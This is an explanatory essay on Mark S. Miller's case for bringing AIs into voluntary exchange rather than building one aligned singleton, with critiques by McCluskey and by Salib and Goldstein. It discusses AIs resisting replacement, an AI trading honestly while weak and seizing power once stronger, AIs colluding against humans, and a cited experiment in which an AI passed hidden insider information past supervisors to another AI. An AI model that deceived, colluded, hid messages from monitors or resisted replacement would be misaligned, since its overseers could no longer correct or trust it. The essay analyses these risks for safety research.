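# Mark S. Miller on welcoming AIs into voluntary cooperation

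## Who Mark S. Miller is and what he proposes

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who thinks advanced AIs should join the voluntary exchange that already links people, companies and governments. Many AIs with different goals would trade with humans and with each other, any of them could refuse a deal, and none would grow strong enough to rule the rest. He opposes building one supremely powerful AI and trying to give it the right values.

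Miller worked out most of the case with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that supports work on powerful new technologies. Duettmann now runs it, and Miller is a senior fellow there.

### Markets inside computers

Miller came to AI safety from software engineering. His Foresight Institute biography mentions Project Xanadu, a 1979 hypertext project, and Miller columns, the side-by-side folder lists that many file browsers use. The work behind his views on AI began in 1983, as he recalled in an on-stage interview, Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025). He worked with K. Eric Drexler, who is better known for his writing on nanotechnology. In 1988, when Miller was at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, the two published three papers on what they called agoric systems,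 after the Greek word for marketplace.

Miller and Drexler wanted software more capable than anything a person could design directly, and they hoped to get it from markets in which programs trade with one another. Markets need property, which human law protects mostly by catching thieves afterwards. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) pointed out that a computer system can make theft impossible. They wrote that a program inside such a system could no more steal than a person could travel faster than light. The system relies on encapsulation, which means that each piece of a program keeps its data where no other piece can reach it, and the others can only send it requests. Cryptography can supply money that nobody can forge.

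They also asked what behavior a given set of rules would encourage. As a test case, they used a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Axelrod had programs play about 200 rounds against each opponent. A very simple program called "tit for tat" won by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

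Miller and Drexler ran a population version of the game with tit for tat, "suckers" who always cooperate and "con men" who always defect. The con men multiplied while they had suckers to exploit, but once the suckers grew scarce, tit for tat drove the con men to extinction. This result didn't require the players to be well-meaning. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that they had picked starting conditions that made the point clearly, and that con men could have won Axelrod's tournament if enough suckers had entered it. They offered much of what they said about more complex systems as hypotheses to test. The result also assumes that every player can retaliate.

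Encapsulation is closely related to object-capability security, the field Miller is known for and for which he designed a programming language, E. On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a card game could in principle read that person's email. Under object-capability rules, a program can do only what it has been given the means to do. The card game gets a window and somewhere to store scores, but no access to the email. In their 2017 paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann trace the idea to 1966 and attribute its slow adoption to the cost of rebuilding a multi-trillion-dollar stock of existing software. They say it matters for AI because, to the degree that a system is formally secure, it stays secure however intelligent the attacker is.

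Smart contracts apply the same thinking to promises. A smart contract is a program that holds the assets in an agreement and releases them when someone meets the terms. In the three authors' example, Bob wants to buy a gourd from an anonymous Alice for ten shekels, but once she has the money she has no reason to deliver, so a trade they both want doesn't happen. An escrow that pays her on proof of delivery makes the trade possible. Miller has worked on such tools for decades. According to another Foresight Institute biography, he has also been a research scientist at Google and a member of the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript. He is now chief scientist of Agoric, a smart-contract company that takes its name from the 1988 papers. In the 2024 interview, he said that he and Drexler were aiming in the 1980s for a new technical base for inventing institutions.

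### What the terms mean

A *voluntary interaction* is one that each party is free to refuse, and so normally enters only when it expects to benefit. Buying bread is voluntary, unlike handing a wallet to a robber. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann extend the idea to software in Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter of their book. They write that humans consent "freely", while a non-human player takes part voluntarily if its response follows from its own "internal logic". By that test, a program acts voluntarily when it answers a request by running its own code, but not when another program has altered its memory.

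In the chapter, a change is *Pareto-preferred* when at least one party prefers the new situation and none prefers the old one, as when two stamp collectors swap duplicates. The three authors have two reasons for choosing this standard over the more familiar one of raising the total benefit. First, suppose a change gives Alice ten units of benefit and takes three from Bob. The total goes up, but Bob will resist, Alice will expect him to resist, and each now has a motive to weaken the other first. Second, if Alice is a person and Bob is a machine built very differently, there may be no common unit in which to add her gain to his loss. Each of them can still rank two outcomes, which is all a Pareto comparison requires.

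An interaction can be voluntary without being Pareto-preferred, though the argument relies on the two usually going together. People agree to things they later regret, and a factory and its customers may both profit while its smoke harms a neighbor who had no say. People can also refuse a Pareto-preferred deal. As the three authors acknowledge, Bob may think Alice's share is unfair and turn down an offer that would leave him better off.

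A *singleton* is a single agent, here a superintelligent AI, that dominates the world and that nobody else can check, such as one AI in command of every army. A *multipolar world* has many powerful agents, none of which can dominate the rest, roughly like today's nuclear-armed states. Miller has called the arrival of a singleton a permanent military takeover, but he doesn't think spreading power widely is enough. According to the summary of his talk in Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, the remedy is well-structured institutions modeled on the separation of powers.

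An entity has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, while *legal rights* are granted by a legal system. An entity can have one without the other. A newborn baby has moral status but cannot sign a contract, and a corporation can own land and sue, though few people believe that it can suffer. The podcast notes to a talk by Miller, Foresight Institute's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, include the remark that the law already treats corporations as persons. An AI that traded would need a secure way to hold things and make agreements, and it could have that whether or not it had moral status.

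### Civilization as a superintelligence

Miller uses the word *superintelligence* for any system far better than individual humans at solving most problems, whereas most writers reserve it for a future AI. On Miller's definition, superintelligences already exist. The idea goes back to a thought experiment in the 1988 paper, in which an experimenter passes problems through a window into a sealed box, along with rewards for solving them. Algae and fish in the box would "solve" a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, but would mostly ignore the rewards. An intelligent person would solve a different and broader set. An entire industrial civilization, which includes algae and fish as well as Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, could solve a vastly greater range. Miller and Drexler proposed that range as a measure of an ecosystem's "intelligence" (the quotation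 marks are theirs).

Peterson and colleagues argued in 2017 that civilization consists largely of entities, including people, institutions and programs, making requests of one another. A baker requests a loan from a bank, and the bank's software requests a credit record from another company's software. No participant understands the whole system, but together they do things that none of them could do alone. As machines improve, they will supply a growing share of the intelligence, perhaps most of it. Peterson and colleagues think this changes little, because the greater intelligence will still be that of civilization, which will include the new machines.

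Miller has said that he came to the book through an argument with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) drew much attention to the dangers of AI. He found Bostrom's picture of a perfected AI ruler "very totalitarian", but he agreed that the world would come to contain powerful minds quite unlike human ones, and that this could go very badly. He saw that people had faced this problem before. A state or a large company has human members but does not reason as a human does, and he said that for most of history large institutions were instruments of terrible oppression. He credits the improvement to inventions of the last few hundred years for dividing power, including democracy, the rule of law and double-entry bookkeeping.

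The box measures the breadth of what a system can do but leaves out speed. Peterson and colleagues concede that institutions fall short of the usual idea of superintelligence on this point, since they go no faster than a human on a task that cannot be split among many workers. The argument also has a larger limit. The authors claim that civilization is the superintelligence that counts for a "slow takeoff", in which AI improves gradually and in many places at once. But they accepted Bostrom's view that a sudden takeoff was more likely, and in that case a single AI could displace civilization before becoming a part of it. Their answer is to prevent such a takeover, but the premise about civilization does not by itself show that anyone can.

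### A direction without a goal

A box full of clever people might solve problems for anyone who paid, including a tyrant. So the authors must also claim that civilization tends to serve the humans in it. They cannot say that it wants to. An agent with a *utility function* ranks every possible outcome on a single scale and acts to get the highest-ranked outcome it can. Civilization has no such scale, because its members want different things and never have to agree on one ranking.

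Civilization does have what Peterson and colleagues call a tropism, a tendency to grow in certain directions, as a plant grows toward light without having light as a goal. The book calls civilization's tropism "paretotropism". People accept the deals they expect to gain from and refuse the others. Over time, they leave arrangements that disappoint them and join ones that work. Many groups bargain independently, so one stalled negotiation does not hold up the rest. Repeated across billions of people, this process moves the world toward states that its inhabitants prefer by their own standards. The freedom to refuse a deal is as important as the freedom to make one, because deals that people could not refuse would not show what anyone wants.

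The three authors think civilization is safe because it lacks an overall goal, which a planner might see as a defect. They see it as a "negotiated compromise" among many ends, so no single mistaken goal can take over all of it. They borrow a comparison from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who thought of a mind as a society of competing parts. A person guided only by hunger would soon die, and people stay alive because hunger has to compete with the fear of pain and other desires.

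The 2017 paper repeatedly uses the word "imperfectly" in describing this process, and the qualification is justified. Coercion still exists. The authors rely on the psychologist Steven Pinker's history of violence for the claim that the balance keeps shifting toward voluntary dealings, a trend that could reverse. Someone who answers a request may not serve the requester's interests, and bystanders get hurt. The whole tendency also favors humans only while they have labor or capital to offer, a worry that led the authors to take up Drexler's idea of sharing out the unclaimed resources of space. They speak of thousands of years in which norms and laws have taught people to cooperate, whereas Miller, speaking for himself, dates decent relations with large institutions to the last few centuries. That is a much shorter record from which to predict how new kinds of minds will behave. The book is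 less guarded than the paper. Its chapter on AIs, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, calls civilization a superintelligence "aligned with human interests" without the qualifier "imperfectly."

Bayesian Investor, an early reader, doubted in the blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) that the central term, voluntary interaction, was clear enough to build on. Some Amish communities object to bright colors on their buggies, but governments want them to display orange safety triangles. Whether that is coercion seems to depend on whether a road is somebody's property or a commons. Similarly, a large enough population of AIs would give off enough heat to warm the Earth, and it is unclear whether the humans who live there have agreed to that. In both cases the answer depends on who owned what before anyone began to trade, which the principle of voluntary interaction does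 not settle.

### The texts

The 2017 paper, prepared for a colloquium on catastrophic risk at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the most careful statement of the position. Foresight Institute's recording of Miller's talk on the same theme, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, is dated 2 May 2018. Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, gives the full treatment and is available as a free online text and a 182-page printed book. It was online by 6 July 2022, the date of the Bayesian Investor post. The Foresight Institute calls it a "living book", and the authors have revised the online chapters since then, so wording can differ between versions.

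Duettmann (2024) began posting an updated and "much simplified" version of *Gaming the Future* in October 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. At least one chapter followed in January 2025. Duettmann credits Miller and Drexler with the book's key ideas about a world that keeps getting better for everyone by their own standards.

In September 2025 the Foresight Institute released *ASI Risks*, a four-hour debate between Miller and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of halting the development of superintelligent AI. Peterson moderated. The debate appears to be Miller's latest extended statement on the subject, and he seems to have published nothing more on it in 2026.

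## The argument of "Gaming the Future" for including AIs

In their chapter on AIs, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann ask the reader to pretend that the world already has secure computers. They then argue for bringing AIs into the existing web of voluntary exchange. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone seems about to gain control of the world through a singleton, rivals have a reason to attack first.
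2. Nobody knows how to give a singleton values that would be good for everyone living under it.
3. Many AIs with different goals can keep one another in check.
4. An AI that is only a small part of the world gains by upholding rules that let it use the work of others.

Conclusion: as long as AIs can pursue their goals only through voluntary dealings, humans do not have to judge those goals.

### The danger before a singleton exists

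First-strike instability occurs when fear of a rival's coming dominance gives a reason to attack first. Suppose a nuclear-armed government learns that a laboratory in a rival country is months away from an AI that could disarm everyone else. If the government waits, it may never be able to defend itself again, so bombing the laboratory now can look safer. The rival can foresee this and has a reason to strike even sooner, even if neither side wants a war. "Gaming the Future" points out that believing such an AI is possible creates the same incentive, even if it isn't.

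*Gaming the Future* presents this as one example of how people with a stake in the existing order resist whatever threatens it. Anyone planning a benevolent singleton therefore has to get through a period when others can see it coming and do not trust it.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the chapter on weapons, describes how narrowly the world has escaped nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a warning system that had falsely detected five incoming American missiles. The chapter credits humanity's survival to a few such people and to luck. There is also some evidence from a strategy game in which teams race to develop powerful AI, studied in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The teams often split into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop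 the winner from deploying its AI. Players in a game risk nothing, so the result is weak evidence of what real governments would do.

A world with many AI developers could be unstable too, since each may fear that another is about to pull ahead. *Gaming the Future* responds by distinguishing competition for intelligence from the violent use of it. A country cannot simply stay out of an arms race, because it may lose everything if it falls behind, while a company that falls behind commercially loses customers. If computers were secure and machines with physical power monitored one another, it would be much harder to use a lead in intelligence to conquer others. Until those protections exist, a government has to guess what a rival's AI could do to it.

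### The difficulty of choosing values

If a singleton arrived without a war, its goals would shape everyone's future. "Gaming the Future" questions whether anyone could choose those goals well, because people have disagreed about what is good since philosophy began. It also questions whether goals stay fixed. Evolution favored parents who looked after their children because this spread the parents' genes, but parents now care about their children for the children's own sake, so a means has become an end. A large economy of specialized AIs would contain many means that could become ends in the same way, in minds very different from human ones.

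Peterson and colleagues objected in 2017 that the search for the right values makes human safety depend on answering questions that philosophers have never settled. They compared this search to the old question of who should rule. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argued that political thought advanced when people began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler.

They also argued that anyone who could design the first powerful AI to have good goals should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and could then spread the technology to many parties at once. This doesn't quite follow, because a designer might be able to influence an AI's goals and still have no way to restrain it later. Their stronger argument for preferring many AIs is that an error in one AI's goals does less damage when other AIs can contain it.

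### Why an AI would keep to the rules

Without expecting AIs to be kind, *Gaming the Future* predicts that a small player will respect the rules because most of what it wants depends on work that others do. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann 2025), a revised chapter of the book, extends the point to a player who would sometimes gain by cheating. Weaker rules would make it easier for that player to cheat others, but also easier for everyone else to cheat that player.

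Duettmann calls voluntary dealing a Schelling point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling for a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. For instance, two armies may accept a river as their border because it is the obvious place to stop.

An illustration with invented numbers shows when this reasoning works. An AI can trade in every round and earn 1 each time. It values a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff now, which is a discount factor of 0.95. Trading forever is then worth

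1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20.

The AI can instead make one attempt to seize power. The attempt succeeds with probability *p* and pays 1,000. If it fails, the AI gets nothing and nobody trades with it again. The attempt is worth 1,000 × *p* on average, so cooperation is the better choice only if 1,000 × *p* is less than 20, which means that *p* must be below 2%. Other assumptions move the threshold:

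| Assumption | Value of trading forever | Cooperation is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 2% |
| Trade pays 2 per round | 40 | 4% |
| Discount factor is 0.99 | 100 | 10% |
| Seizing power pays 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| A failed attempt costs 100 | 20 | about 11% |

The calculation doesn't depend on goodwill. An AI that cares nothing for humans will trade when *p* is 1%, because the gamble is then worth only 10. If the same AI, with the same goals, becomes stronger and *p* rises to 5%, the gamble is worth 50 and the AI will attack. The size of the prize matters just as much, and control of the whole future might be worth far more than 1,000 in these units.

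The last row shows the value of deterrence. But tit for tat could retaliate only because its opponents had to face it again, and after a successful seizure of power, nobody would be able to punish whoever seized it.

An AI could also wait to attack until it is more likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of success is 1% now but will be 10% in 20 rounds. Trading for 20 rounds and then attacking is worth about 49, while trading forever is worth 20. For those 20 rounds, nobody could tell this AI from an honest partner by watching how it trades, so good behavior from weak AIs is poor evidence of what strong ones will do.

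*Gaming the Future* accepts that its argument depends on the balance of power. It says the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can break down if one entity grows almost as large as the rest of the world. The book's last chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, says that future minds must expect to gain more, and ideally immensely more, from using the arrangements they inherit than from trying to overthrow them. This is the same comparison as in the illustration, though the book does not estimate either side of it.

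### The US Constitution as a model

"Gaming the Future" relies on other AIs to keep any single AI from growing too strong. It quotes Drexler's remark that institutions already control other institutions, which suggests that AI systems could control AI systems. Its main example is the US Constitution. The framers assumed that officials would abuse power if they could, so they gave each official only the power the job required. Object-capability security applies the same rule to software, which keeps a card game out of its user's email. The framers also set institutions with conflicting interests against one another. This makes government slow, but the authors consider the delay worthwhile.

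Peterson and colleagues call this approach "depessimizing", which means trying to avoid the worst outcome instead of aiming for the best. They think the worst possible futures are so bad, and so numerous, that humanity would do extraordinarily well just to avoid them. The approach also requires less agreement, because people who could never agree on an ideal society may still agree that they don't want a tyrant.

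Duettmann attributes the U.S. Constitution's stability to self-interest. Each political faction would like to rewrite it in its own favor, but all of them fear what a new constitutional convention might produce, so they accept the existing text. AIs might likewise keep rules that none of them considers ideal.

Peterson and colleagues say that the Constitution kept most of its mechanisms and its purpose for 150 years and keeps much of both today. In the chapter on weapons, they concede that the division of power no longer works as well as its designers intended. Duettmann mentions a 1976 exception that lets the government override citizens' rights in an emergency, under which 35 emergencies were in force in 2020. Peterson and colleagues also admire the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement that ended the Thirty Years' War and obliged certain powers to defend anyone injured under it. It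 lasted a long time before it collapsed, which they accept because they want the balance to last only until more intelligent minds can take over maintaining it.

*Gaming the Future* acknowledges that the task is harder with AIs than it was for the framers of the US Constitution. The framers understood human nature and had centuries of political history to draw on, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AIs. Checks among powerful people also do not necessarily protect anyone else. The Constitution of 1787 carefully divided power among people who already had some, but it left slavery in place. Humans living among much more capable AIs could similarly be left unprotected.

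### Six techniques for aligning an agent

Even if no AI can take over, a person who asks one for help needs some assurance that it will do what she wants. Economists call the person making the request the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The 2017 paper includes six techniques for aligning the agent's decisions with the principal's wishes, from earlier work by Miller and Bill Tulloh. Someone who wants an AI to manage her savings can:

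- select a suitable agent
- inspect how it works
- allow it to use only certain accounts
- explain her request clearly
- reward it for cooperating
- monitor the results.

The techniques make up for one another's gaps. An AI that can use only one of a person's accounts cannot empty the others, but it might still invest the money in that account badly because a broker pays it to. To prevent this, the person has to look at the AI's rewards as well as its permissions. "Gaming the Future" argues that the same reasoning should apply however intelligent the agent is.

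The Foresight Institute chapter itself gives reasons to doubt the argument for including AIs. Human contracts never cover everything, and custom fills in what they leave out. Most people also feel shame and lie imperfectly, which may not be true of AIs. The chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had damaging inside information about Microsoft and instructions not to reveal it. When someone asked for investment advice, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. People didn't understand the remark, but another AI worked out the hidden message and changed its investment advice. If AIs can exchange messages that their supervisors don't understand, monitoring them becomes much less useful, and so does having one AI watch another.

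### McCluskey's objections

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, takes up this problem in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022). He argues that the Constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs will probably have better tools for cooperation than humans do, so they may cooperate more with one another than with humans. He compares the position of humans to that of cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and even to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no way to influence that decision.

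In the trade-or-seize illustration, ten AIs that shared the prize equally would get 100 each, so each would have a reason to join the attempt if the group's chance of success were above 20%. That threshold is much higher than 2%, but ten AIs acting together may also be much harder to stop than one.

AIs that can read one another's code could prove how they will behave, and so make promises that humans cannot match. *Gaming the Future* warns against letting AIs "out-cooperate" humans in this way, but it offers no method of preventing it and says only that society may have to grow into an answer. McCluskey turns to Drexler, who suggests using varied AIs to propose answers and others to criticize them. Each would start every task without memories of earlier ones and receive only the information the task requires. McCluskey thinks these precautions are affordable, but that ordinary developers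 won't bother with them unless many people worry about collusion. He estimates a 50% chance that the precautions would allow enough time to find a more stable solution.

McCluskey also disputes the book's comparison of a singleton to a central planner. Central planning fails because no planner can know what millions of people know, and the authors expect a single AI ruler to fail for the same reason. But a shared goal does not require a central plan. Some companies give employees shares so that everyone wants higher profits, and McCluskey thinks these companies tend to plan less from the center because they trust their staff more. A singleton could similarly let many parts of itself try competing strategies. The book does not answer this objection. It removes a reason to expect that a singleton would be incompetent, but it does not address the fear of a first strike or the difficulty of choosing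 values.

The strategy in *Gaming the Future* is to avoid the worst outcome, but McCluskey also disagrees with the book about what that outcome is. The book treats even the best kind of world takeover as a worst case, to be stopped no matter what. McCluskey would much rather live under an AI dictator that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, since he and Putin share many goals because they are both human. If extinction is worse than dictatorship, a plan that makes dictatorship less likely but extinction more likely could be a bad one. *Gaming the Future* never compares the two risks.

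McCluskey's example of waste heat shows how AIs could harm humans without attacking them. He wonders whether the AIs would ignore the warming of the Earth. They might also decide that humans would be safer as uploads (minds copied into computers) and were too immature to choose for themselves.

"Gaming the Future" offers a partial reply in its closing chapter, which says that the meaning of "voluntary" emerges from negotiation. People have already made control over their own bodies non-negotiable, for example, while rights to resources in space remain open. This explains how a rule about heat could come about. But the result depends on the strength of the parties, and the rule about voluntary dealing is supposed to protect the weaker one. If AIs already held most of the power when the talks began, humans could end up with very little protection, and the AIs could still call the result voluntary.

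McCluskey's broadest objection is that the book doesn't show why everyone would follow the rule. He accepts that most people have gained as voluntary cooperation has spread, but this hasn't persuaded people to stop spaying cats, and he says a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. One simple rule for everybody may suit humans because they find it hard to agree on good complicated ones. AIs may be better at this, and they could agree on a rule that protects AIs and leaves humans out.

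"Gaming the Future" blames human cruelty to animals on the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. Humans, unlike animals, have a chance to set up such a framework before the stronger party, in this case AIs, arrives. AIs would still need a reason to keep the framework once they could replace it, and trade might give them one if humans still had something to offer.

The other possible reason is force. *Gaming the Future* proposes an "active shield", a network of automated sensors and defensive machines that many parties would run. The machines would watch one another as well as everyone else, and if one began to misbehave, the others would shut it down. But a country able to build the shield could also build a version without the restraints, so its rivals would have a reason to attack before the shield was finished. This would recreate the first-strike instability that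 the argument began with. The Foresight Institute chapter on weapons says, "We have no simple answer to this problem," and expresses a "great fear" that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

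## Who would own what: capital for humans and rights for AIs

Trade protects humans only while they have something that AIs want to buy. In the Foresight Institute chapter on AIs, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept that AIs may one day outdo humans at everything. They answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at every task can still gain by leaving some tasks to others.

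### What humans could sell

As an invented example, suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 4 units of research for a repair, the AI saves 6 and the person gains 3. Any exchange rate between 1 and 10 units per repair leaves both better off.

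That price may still be too low to live on. The AI will never pay more than 10 for an hour of the person's repair work. Suppose AIs could produce 15 units of research with the land and energy she needs to stay alive for each hour she works. They will bid the price of that land and energy up to 15, which she cannot pay if she earns 10. She will starve even though trading leaves her better off than not trading.

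Whether this happens depends on what AIs run short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live and it can give them energy or vaccine formulas in return. But people do need energy, so if the AI is short of that, they compete with it for what it needs most, and it gains more by taking the power supply and letting them starve.

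Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade can become more valuable as AIs improve. If the AI in the example doubled its research output, it would pay up to 20 for a repair. But AIs would then get twice as much research out of the same land and energy, so the cost of living could rise from 15 to 30.

"Gaming the Future" suggests that people might keep up by improving themselves, perhaps by merging with AIs. One reader of the online chapter objected that voluntary interaction has been good for humans but not for orangutans, which have abilities that humans lack and still contribute nothing to human society. The reader expected humans to end up in the orangutans' place. The reader also argued that merging would not help, because the best chess player is a machine working alone, and adding a human improves it no more than adding an orangutan would.

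Unlike orangutans, humans could agree to terms with AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if someone could explain the job and the pay. AIs and humans can talk, so they don't face that obstacle to trade, but humans would still need something to sell.

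The same reader pointed out that people make systematic mistakes, so a deal that someone accepts freely can still harm them. A superintelligent AI would presumably be good at finding such deals. Screening them out would require a reliable way to tell which trades are good for people, which the voluntary approach was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a more serious objection to the book's argument than the one about orangutans, because it applies even if human work keeps its value. Societies already have crude protections, such as cooling-off periods and laws against fraud, but designed them for sellers about as clever as the buyers.

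### Capital for everyone

The 2017 paper is more pessimistic about human work than the book. Peterson and colleagues expected that once AIs matched general human intelligence and were widely used, human skills would have little or no economic value. They saw that this threatened their own argument, since civilization serves people who have something to exchange. People without useful skills would need capital, which in the paper means both physical things and claims such as company shares.

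Capital would be very valuable in such an economy. Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's description of an economy that doubles in size within weeks. If output doubled every month and investments kept pace, someone who started with $1,000 would have about $4 million after a year. These gains would not reach people who started with nothing to invest, and many people today live almost entirely on what they earn by working.

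Governments could take capital from its present owners and share it out, but the owners would resist. The authors add that repeated sharing seems to reward people for having many children, which creates more opposition. They prefer to hand out something that nobody owns yet. Drexler proposed in 1986 that every human alive on a chosen "Inheritance Day" should receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. The shares would be permanent and tradeable. There would be no second distribution, so people born later would depend on what others gave or left them. AIs would get no shares either, and would have to buy what they wanted from humans.

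The usual way to acquire empty land has been to occupy and develop it. Peterson and colleagues object that this makes people waste effort racing one another to claim it. They rely instead on the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that trade will put resources to efficient use, whoever owns them at the start, if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing.

For example, suppose an asteroid is worth 10 to Ann and 50 to an AI that mines metals. If Ann owns it, the AI might buy it from her for 30. If the AI owns it, the AI keeps it. The AI mines the asteroid either way, but Ann gets 30 only if she owned it first. The theorem therefore supports the claim that equal shares would not stop anyone from using space well. It gives no reason to make the shares equal, because a world in which AIs owned everything could also be efficient. Bargaining would also take time and effort, since a company that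 wanted one star system might have to deal with billions of part-owners.

Peterson and colleagues would release some of the inheritance immediately and hold most of it in a trust that pays out gradually, like the trusts parents often set up when they leave money to young children. Few people have experience in managing capital, and nobody has managed a share of outer space, so the trust would prevent anyone from losing the whole inheritance through an early mistake. This partly addresses the worry about harmful trades. It also means that someone has to decide how much freedom people can safely have, so the plan does not rest on consent alone.

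They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be, since people value different parts of it differently. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but dividing the universe among billions is much harder. They mention Poland as a practical model, because it moved from communism to a market economy partly by giving 27 million people vouchers in competing investment funds. They also think the size of space makes small unfairnesses less important. They cite Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds AI safety work, who calculated that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive.

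A share in a distant galaxy won't feed anyone next year, but its owner could sell it or borrow against it if buyers expected the ownership to last. That depends on whether AIs would respect it. In a passage the authors quote, Drexler's proposal requires active shields to protect people from aggression and theft. The plan therefore depends on the defensive network whose construction might provoke a war.

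Self-interest protects people less here than in the trade-or-seize example, where an AI that attacks loses a useful partner. An AI that robbed someone who lived entirely on investments would gain the investments without losing any labor. It might have more reason to hold back if it also owned property and depended on the same laws to keep it.

### What the book implies about AIs

*Gaming the Future* comes close to saying that AIs matter for their own sake. It warns of a future that "ignores the goals of many human and non-human volitional entities", presumably meaning entities that can make choices. The book also says that AIs could come to care about things, because their specialized goals could become "felt goals", as parental care did in humans.

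They take a similar view of animals, calling human treatment of them "atrocities", a word that makes sense only if animals can be wronged.

These passages imply that AIs could have some moral standing, but the chapter on AIs contains no theory of moral status and no list of legal rights. The authors do not explain whether an AI must feel something before its goals count, or whether making choices is enough. They give decentralized autonomous organizations (groups run largely by smart contracts) as an example of non-human entities that civilization is already creating. They say that these organizations are not intelligent, and few people would think it wrong to shut one down.

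The gap matters in practice because the authors expect AIs to sell their services. A company that owns an AI presumably keeps the money it earns and can delete it for turning down work. An AI that faces deletion for refusing is not free to refuse in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, then, the principle of voluntary interaction seems to require that AIs have some protection against their owners, though the authors do not draw this inference in the chapter.

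### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can feel anything.

They start from present law, under which an AI is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI cannot pursue its goals after it has been replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with the following payoffs, in which the AIs' result comes first:

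| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted would secure only a fragile peace. Suppose humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to divide. They must give AIs more than 1,000 to prevent a revolt, which leaves humans less than 2,999. No version of the right will work in that case, because humans would get more by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because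 every improvement in their treatment leaves humans with less.

Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. Humans and AIs could not simply sign a promise of peace, since no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. They could make small bargains that courts can enforce, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each bargain gives each side 3. After 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack:

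| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Each therefore needs confidence that the other will trade, and Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help create it.

The result of 1,667 rounds assumes that a payoff in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more rounds. With gains of 3 per round, that is true only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. At 0.95, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, so no number of rounds will bring it to 5,000. Larger gains would make a lower factor sufficient, since 300 per round would be worth 6,000 even at 0.95. So rights make peaceful trade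 possible, but trade must also be valuable enough compared with what an attacker could take.

Salib and Goldstein support their model with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that commerce can reduce hostility between groups, but these groups had similar abilities, and neither could do without human workers.

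The other rights on the list make contracts worth having. If an AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue, a human could force a bargain on it by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their capabilities private. They take no firm position on voting. They would also impose duties, such as reporting to regulators, since an AI that owns property can be fined for neglecting them.

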